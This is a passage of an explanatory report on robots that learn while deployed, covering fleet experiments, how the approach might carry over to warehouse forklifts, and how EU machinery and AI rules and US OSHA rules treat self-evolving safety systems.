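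On the longest task, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, 96 robots practised together and success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, or from 95 to 118 successes in 120 trials. The trials used two robots that had not taken part in the training. With two failures in 120 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%.

The method uses failures without copying them. After a failed trial, the program takes roughly the last three seconds before the failure and searches the successful recordings for similar moments. It then trains more often on what the robots did at those moments. Each recorded sequence of actions has a weight that determines how often the program trains on it, and each search updates the weight:

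$$w_{\text{new}} = 0.88\,w_{\text{old}} + \text{overlap}$$

The overlap measures how much of the sequence lies within the stretches the search found. A sequence that no longer matches any failures loses half its weight after five or six searches, so training focuses on the robots' current problems.

With 16 robots, the success rate for phone packaging rose from 79.2% to 86.7% using the full method, but fell to 64.2% when the program skipped the search and trained on all successes equally. It also fell, to 75.0%, when the robots received a new policy every 100 training steps instead of every 500. When only eight robots practised, even the full method made them worse at both phone packaging and stool assembly. The researchers suggest that a small fleet may not collect varied enough successes. A warehouse that let its own handful of forklifts learn separately could have the same problem.

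The company Physical Intelligence also saw a temporary setback. In *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), its robots folded laundry, made espresso and assembled cardboard boxes. In each round of box building, the robots made 600 attempts on their own and 360 more in which people stepped in to correct them. Boxes finished per hour fell after the first round and doubled only after the second, although the success rate rose both times. The final policy folded and labelled the box within ten minutes in about 90% of attempts.

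Their reward penalizes failure more heavily than Humanoid's does. The robot loses one point for every step and a large fixed number of points if it fails, so working slowly is worthwhile if it avoids a failure. A second network estimates how many steps remain, and the program uses this estimate to label each recorded action as better or worse than expected. The policy trains on both kinds of action, with their labels, and at work the program directs it to produce the better kind. But the robot loses as many points for spilling coffee as for running out of time, so this reward does not distinguish harmful failures from harmless ones either.

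### How much of the gain needs live learning?

Amin and colleagues retrained their policy between rounds, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) updated theirs while the robots were working. They describe this in *Learning while Deploying*, the technical paper behind AgiBot's argument. Sixteen robots sharing one policy restocked shelves, packed shoes, brewed tea, made fruit juice and mixed cocktails for four hours, which gave about 60 hours of robot experience.

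A policy that had only copied demonstrations scored 0.76 on average. Training on older recordings, which included failures, raised the score to 0.88, and the four hours of live practice raised it to 0.95. Nearly two thirds of the gain therefore came before any live practice.

The scores also overstate how well the robot does on longer tasks, because it gets credit for each completed step. The average on the four long tasks was 0.91. If a job has six steps and each succeeds independently 91% of the time, the robot finishes the whole job without a failed step only 57% of the time.

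Wang and colleagues also tested their own version of Physical Intelligence's method, which scored 0.85. This gives some support to live learning, but the two methods differ in how they learn as well as when they update the policy, so the timing may not explain the difference in scores. A fair test would compare updating the policy during the day with updating it overnight, using the same new data.

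Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Mulligan*, kept the policy fixed within each round because they consider a stable policy better suited to physical work than one that keeps changing. A single arm at Stanford University learned to put a marker into a holder, thread a nut onto a peg and press a cable into two clips. The team noticed that failures cluster. One policy succeeded 86% of the time, and 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. They therefore began many of the next round's trials at positions where the robot had just failed.

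If the robot made a big mistake, such as dropping an object on the way, the operator corrected it and then demonstrated the whole task again from the same starting position. Otherwise the robot would learn how to pick up a dropped object but not how to avoid dropping it. After the first round, the success rate for inserting the marker was 38% with these extra demonstrations and 14% without them. The difference had disappeared by the second round.

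The operator and the robot together completed 98% of 1,009 training trials across the three tasks, and at least 90% in every round. So a robot can do useful work while it is still learning, if a person is watching. The robot alone was much less reliable, and even in the last round it seated only half of the cable clips.

### The people behind the practice

| Robots | What people did during practice | Where it happened |
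|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Not stated | The company's own robots, before delivery to customers |
| Amin and colleagues | Judged results, corrected the robot in some trials, reset the scene | Box building modelled on factory work |
| Wang and colleagues | Took over when a robot needed correcting | Four-hour experiments with shop and kitchen tasks |
| Yu and colleagues | Judged results, watched for danger, reset the scene | One site set up for collecting data |
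| Ankile and colleagues | Placed the objects, took over when the robot failed | University laboratory |

None of these experiments shows robots learning among employees who had other work to do. Physical Intelligence's experiment comes closest to a working line, because a factory did real packaging with boxes the robot had assembled. AgiBot has also announced a pilot production line with the electronics manufacturer Longcheer, where its robots use reinforcement learning. That would be a better test than a fleet set up for research, but the announcement doesn't provide a record of what the robots broke while they learned.

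Humanoid does not report how many parts or goods its robots damaged. Amin and colleagues thank their technicians for repairing the robots, but this does not show whether practice caused the damage. At Stanford, the operator could not correct some mistakes, such as when the robot knocked an object off the table, and the team counted those trials as failures.

Yu and colleagues kept the most detailed log. On the day when 96 robots practised phone packaging, 22 of them had a total of 30 faults. Several faults shared a cause, and after grouping these the team counted one event every 22 minutes. Nineteen of the 30 faults began with a computer or network problem, such as a machine running out of memory. Nine began in the hardware, for example in a joint, a battery or a sensor, and in the other two the robot was not ready. The fleet lost only 1.3% of its working time to the faults, because the other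 robots carried on. Yu and colleagues did not attribute any fault to exploration, so the log is evidence of how much upkeep a fleet needs, not of how much damage learning causes.

One of their precautions would matter greatly on a forklift. The policy runs on remote servers, so a command can arrive after the robot has failed and restarted, and would then move it based on a situation that no longer exists. The software therefore labels every command and discards any from before the restart. Unlike the forklift at the bottling plant, the robot starts again only after somebody has reset the scene.

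The fleet completed 9,834 trials in just under seven working hours, so on average a robot somewhere on the site needed a reset every two and a half seconds. Resetting a robot at a table means reaching in to unpack a phone, but doing the same number of resets with forklifts would mean walking up to a truck and its pallet almost 10,000 times in a day, with some risk each time.

### From a fixed arm to a forklift among people

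Humanoid's wrist stop reacts only after contact. That is acceptable for an arm that gives way, but a forklift keeps moving after its sensors register a force. With the reaction time and braking used earlier for a loaded truck, it travels another 3.5 centimetres at 0.1 metres a second, 13.5 centimetres at 0.3 metres a second, and 2.6 metres at 2 metres a second. A force sensor on the forks could therefore protect a pallet when the truck creeps into it, but not a person in an aisle.

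Backing out would also work less well for a forklift than for an arm at a fixed station. The arm retraces a path it has just taken, which is probably still clear, but somebody may have stepped into the space behind a forklift. The reverse movement would need its own protective field and would have to be slow enough not to drag a half-seated pallet off the forks. Backing out also could not undo a dropped load.

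Ending a trial at each stop could still be useful on a forklift. If the truck lost its reward at every protective stop, it would learn to slow down earlier near people, which would mean fewer hard stops and shaken loads. However, it would learn to avoid triggering the sensor, which is not quite the same as avoiding people. It would lose no reward for lowering the forks onto somebody outside the sensors' view, as at the bottling plant. Wang and colleagues list a related limitation of their method, which "does not explicitly model execution safety".

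Forklifts are also harder to supervise than robot arms at a table. When an arm starts to make a mistake, the operator usually has time to take over, and the worst outcome may be a dropped marker. If a person needs one second to notice a mistake and react, a loaded truck moving at 1 metre a second travels a metre in that time and another 0.8 metres before it stops. A supervisor could prevent many bad pallet entries at creeping speed but few collisions at travelling speed.

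Forklifts also meet a wider range of conditions than most robots that have learned quickly on real hardware, and that can make learning much harder. In simulations by Ankile and colleagues, a standard reinforcement learning method solved 84% of trials when a nut started within a small area, but none when the nut and its peg could be almost anywhere on the table. A related method, with a person intervening, solved 94% in the small area and 2% in the large one.

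Practising one difficult manoeuvre is the part of the argument that applies best to forklifts. Humanoid improved a whole job by practising only the picking, and a forklift could likewise practise only its final approach and fork entry, while conventional software did all the other driving. It could practise at creeping speed under the limits suggested earlier, with its load low and people kept away. The results with cans and bags suggest that some of the skill would carry over to other pallets, but engineers would have to measure how much.

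Forklifts, perhaps even more than robot arms, run into rare problems that appear only in service. But a truck doesn't have to change its behaviour while it works for those problems to be used in training. The trucks can record their failures, engineers can retrain the policy on records from the whole fleet, and each site can receive the new version after testing. Amin and colleagues got large improvements from retraining in rounds, as did Ankile and colleagues. However, Amin and colleagues say they chose rounds for convenience and regard continuous learning as a promising next step.

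The main drawback of working in rounds is delay. Suppose a new supplier's pallets cause 50 extra failures a day at a site and the next version takes a week to arrive. The delay would lead to 350 extra failures, and at the 1% damage rate used earlier, three or four of them would do damage. The site could avoid most of these failures by having a human driver handle those pallets until the new version was ready.

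## The European Union's rules for machines whose behaviour changes

A company that retrains its forklifts' policy every week needs to know whether it may install each new version without another safety assessment. In Europe, that will soon depend on the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which deals explicitly with machines that learn. It replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. According to its recitals, which explain the legislators' reasons before the binding articles, newer machines can learn to perform new actions, and the old directive left gaps in dealing with such technology (*Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery*, 2023).

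The Machinery Regulation's starting date was originally 14 January 2027, but a correction moved it to 20 January, according to IBF Solutions, a maker of compliance software. Industry groups wanted longer delays. In CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), they asked for the cybersecurity rules to wait until December 2027 and for at least two more years before learned safety systems need outside assessment. The European Union amended the law in July 2026 without granting either request, and a note to the Northern Ireland Assembly from the end of that month still gives 20 January 2027 as the starting date.

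The law binds companies that make, import or sell machines, and it applies directly in every member state. A warehouse operator that builds a forklift for its own use counts as a manufacturer. An operator that only buys and uses forklifts mostly falls under national workplace rules. Machines designed specially for research and used temporarily in laboratories are exempt. Toyota's model forklift would probably qualify for this exemption, but a forklift practising in a customer's loading bay would not.

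### What counts as self-evolving behaviour

The law uses the term "self-evolving behaviour" for machine behaviour that changes through learning but gives no technical definition of it, as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out. A control policy that keeps learning while the robot works clearly fits the term, but a neural network that the maker trained and then froze may or may not.

The recitals support both readings. They exempt software "incapable of learning or evolving" from the outside assessment of learned safety systems, and a frozen network can no longer learn. But they describe the exempt software as programmed only to carry out certain automated functions, which hardly fits a network that learned from a million pictures. Legislators also justified the outside assessment by citing the systems' opacity and dependence on data, and a frozen network still has both. Intertek considers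 the term much broader than many engineers would assume. Until a court or the European Commission settles the question, the maker of a frozen person detector would be wise to plan for an outside assessment.

### Duties for a machine that learns

Before selling a machine that learns, the maker must assess the foreseeable hazards that its intended changes, including planned software updates, could create over its lifetime. For a forklift that will keep improving how it inserts its forks into pallets, the maker would have to work out how fast it could learn to approach and how hard it could learn to push.

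The control system must keep a learning machine within its "defined task and movement space". For a forklift, this could be a set of mapped aisles, a maximum lifting height and a list of pallet types. The policy may change within those limits. However, the maker sets the limits, so how well the rule protects people depends on the maker's risk assessment.

Another rule, which covers all machines and explicitly includes the learning phase, forbids both the machine and its operators to change settings or rules where the change could lead to a hazardous situation. This would have covered the software edit that sent a driverless vehicle into a woman's work area in 2019. It also makes free exploration near people very hard to justify, since the maker would need fixed limits that keep every change harmless. Makers must also pay particular attention to preventing held loads from falling, a strong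 reason not to let a forklift practise with its load raised.

A learning machine must record data about how its safety software makes decisions and keep the data available for a year. Every machine must also keep a log of its safety-software versions for five years after each upload. Both records are meant to show authorities that the machine complies with the rules. Decision records might have helped the investigators in Washington State, but a forklift like that one would not have to keep them, because the requirement applies only to learning machines.

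People must also be able to correct a learning machine at all times to keep it safe. The law does not prescribe a method. Engineers usually cannot remove a single unwanted behaviour from a neural network by hand, so a correction would probably mean restoring an earlier version, tightening a fixed limit or taking the truck out of service.

Autonomous mobile machines must, where relevant, have a supervisory function that lets a person monitor them remotely. The supervisor may use it only to stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position. They could not use it to guide the forks into a pallet, although several of the robots that learned at work learned from corrections of that kind. For such corrections, the maker would have to provide a separate remote control that meets its own safety requirements.

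### Which learned parts need an outside assessor

Most machines reach the European market without an outside check. The maker assesses the machine, compiles the technical documents, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. The maker of an ordinary driverless forklift can follow this procedure because the law's list of higher-risk products does not include forklifts as such.

The list does include safety systems with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, whether sold separately or built into a machine. Their makers must have them assessed by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised for this work. If the system is built into a truck, the notified body assesses only that system. A truck maker that buys an already assessed detector does not need a second assessment just to install it.

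The list also includes conventional devices that detect people and controllers that carry out safety functions. Manufacturers may assess these products themselves if they fully apply *harmonised standards*, European technical standards that the Commission has formally cited as a way to meet the law. Otherwise, a notified body must assess them too, as the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which discusses the law with the Commission, noted in April.

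A notified body can examine a sample of the product and issue a certificate valid for up to five years. The maker must then report any modification that may affect the product's compliance and get additional approval for it.

### When a change makes someone a new manufacturer

A *substantial modification* is a physical or digital change to a machine already on the market or in service that meets all of these conditions:

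- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It calls for new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Any company that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties and must have the affected machine assessed again. The last condition is hard to meet. Someone who deletes a forbidden area from a forklift's map increases the risk, but restoring the map would remove the added risk without any new device. The change might therefore not count as substantial, although it could still break the rule against hazardous changes to settings.

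### One forklift in three versions

| Forklift | Who assesses the learned part | Is an update a substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy, conventional protective stop | The truck maker | There are no updates |
| Policy updated monthly by the maker, conventional stop | The truck maker, for each version | Usually not, if the original assessment covered it |
| Person detector that keeps learning on site | Its maker and a notified body | Usually not, but the certificate may need additional approval |

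If the policy is frozen, the truck maker assesses the whole forklift, and the makers of the scanner and safety controller assess those parts. The policy does not need assessment by a notified body as long as it has no safety function. But if the maker relied on the policy to slow the forklift at blind corners, and used this to justify a shorter protective field, the policy would help protect people and the maker would have to consider whether it counts as a learned safety system. The maker can avoid this problem by setting a fixed speed limit at corners.

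The forklift with monthly updates can follow the same procedure if the maker planned for them. Its risk assessment might cover any policy that drives at up to 1 metre a second near corners and lifts only approved loads. A version that only lines up the forks better would stay within that range. If a later version took the corners at 1.5 metres a second, a loaded truck's stopping distance would grow from 0.80 to 1.58 metres, by the earlier figures. If the site then needed another scanner, connected to the safety controller, the update would probably meet the last two conditions for a substantial modification.

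The first condition is harder to apply because the law does not specify when the manufacturer must have planned the change. A manufacturer could argue that it plans every update it writes. The recitals point to a stricter reading, since they tie the risk assessment to updates foreseen when the machine goes on the market. If so, a vague promise of "future improvements" would not cover the faster version. Under either reading, the manufacturer remains responsible for selling trucks that comply. If the warehouse retrained the policy itself and installed the faster version, it could legally become the manufacturer.

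The detector that learns on site is much harder to approve. If it updated itself every night and each update might affect compliance, the certificate would need 365 additional approvals a year, which nobody could manage. The maker could instead ask the notified body to approve the learning process together with fixed limits on what it may change. The law requires makers to assess intended evolution, which suggests that legislators did not want to ban learning altogether. But the maker would have to show that no permitted change could make the detector miss someone it had previously detected, and no one has a practical way to show this for a large neural network that retrains freely.

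If the detector nevertheless learned to ignore kneeling people, the definition of substantial modification would fit the case badly, because the law assigns the new duties to a person or company that makes the change, and here the machine changed itself. Responsibility would most naturally stay with the original maker, who designed the machine to learn.

It would be more practical for the maker to retrain the detector in rounds, using pictures collected on site, and get each version approved before installing it. Even a learned detector that can only add stops might need to be assessed by a notified body, because its purpose is to protect people.

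### The AI Act after July 2026

The European Union also has a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, which sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. A person detector trained by machine learning could have fallen fully under both laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, largely removes this overlap. Only a few articles of the AI Act still apply directly to high-risk systems in machinery.

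The Commission must instead add the relevant AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including those on quality management, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. These must apply by 2 August 2028. Makers should then need only one assessment. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), how much protection remains will depend on what the Commission writes. For about 18 months from January 2027, a learned detector will need assessment by a notified body under the machinery rules, but the added AI requirements may not yet apply.

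The amendment also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A part has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the recitals exclude parts meant only for efficiency or automation. A policy that lines up forks seems to be excluded. But the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people, which could cover a policy that drives a five-tonne truck. A separate protective stop strengthens the case for excluding the policy, because a mistake by the policy alone should then not injure anyone in the stop's field.

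### Missing standards and unfinished guidance

In April 2026 the Commission had not published its first decision citing harmonised standards under the new law. It intended to carry over the vast majority of those cited under the old directive, according to CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a summary by Europe's construction-equipment makers. If the Commission has not cited a suitable standard by 20 January 2027, even the maker of an ordinary laser scanner used for conventional stops will need a notified body.

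EUROGIP reported in August that no harmonised standards for AI existed under the machinery rules. In the meantime, makers may use standards cited under the AI Act, but delays in preparing those standards were one reason for the July amendment. IBF Solutions reports that prEN 50742, a planned standard on protecting safety software from tampering, is also late.

Official guidance is also incomplete. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, including one on tampering and the log of safety-software versions. The drafts on learned safety functions did not yet have full approval, and the editors were still working on autonomous mobile machines. Makers of learning forklifts therefore lack advice on the questions that matter most to them, weeks before the law applies. The finished guide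 will not be legally binding.

### American rules put the duty on employers

In the United States, OSHA regulates employers rather than the companies that make forklifts. Its forklift standard, 29 CFR 1910.178, requires employers to train operators and prohibits anyone from standing under raised forks. Where no specific rule covers a hazard, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. A manufacturer does not need a federal assessment of a person detector built with machine learning before selling it.

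The forklift standard bars users from making changes that affect a truck's capacity and safe operation without the manufacturer's prior written approval. A warehouse that retrained its forklifts' policy would probably need that approval, though the rule does not mention learning. The restriction would have little effect if the manufacturer supplied the new policy.

The new edition of B56.5, in effect since December 2025, is an industry standard, not a federal regulation. OSHA can cite such standards as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard. It usually does so after an inspection or an accident, whereas the European rules require an assessment before the machine goes into service. The American approach makes it easier to improve software quickly, but it lets a maker install a worse version without showing it to anyone outside the company.

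### Does repeated assessment delay safer software?

Makers object that an approval requirement can keep a known improvement out of service. Suppose a fleet's camera detectors encounter 1,000 people a week whom the scanners would not detect. The current version misses 2% of them, and a new version misses 1%. Every week of waiting leaves ten more people undetected, or 130 over three months. Most would come to no harm, but a rule meant to protect people would have put them at greater risk. In its call for a delay, CECIMO also complains that makers, especially small ones, have too few experts for several rounds of compliance work.

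Supporters of reassessment reply that an approval covers only the behaviour that the assessor tested. A better average can also hide a new danger. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 people are kneeling. The old version misses 18 standing people and two kneeling ones, while the new version misses two standing people and eight kneeling ones. The number of people missed falls from 20 to ten, but the new version misses four times as many kneeling people, and the man in Washington was probably kneeling when he died. Further training can also make a robot worse overall, as it did for some of AgiBot's fleets.

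The reply is convincing for person detectors, but it does not require a three-month wait. At the 95% confidence used earlier, testers need 29 detections in a row to show that a detector misses fewer than one kneeling person in ten, and about 3,000 to show that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. A computer can run a new version on that many recorded scenes within hours, but the test is valid only if the recordings represent the workplace and the maker did not use them for training. Tests on real trucks would take longer, but they could focus on situations where the old and new versions differ.

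The law also contains a procedure that may be faster, in which a notified body approves and monitors the maker's whole system for designing and testing products instead of examining one product type. The maker must then report planned changes to that system. A new version developed and tested in the approved way might not need its own certificate. Notified bodies have not yet shown how they would apply this procedure to retrained detectors, and it would work only if they checked the maker's tests closely.

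If the maker discovers a dangerous fault, it can have the trucks slowed down or taken out of service while it waits for approval of a new version. The law requires immediate corrective action when a machine does not comply. Slower trucks would reduce output, which would give the maker a good reason to have the new version tested quickly.

The objection is much weaker for the policy that lines up the forks. If the protective stop is separate from that policy, the maker can test and release an improved version without involving a notified body, as long as the change stays within the original risk assessment.
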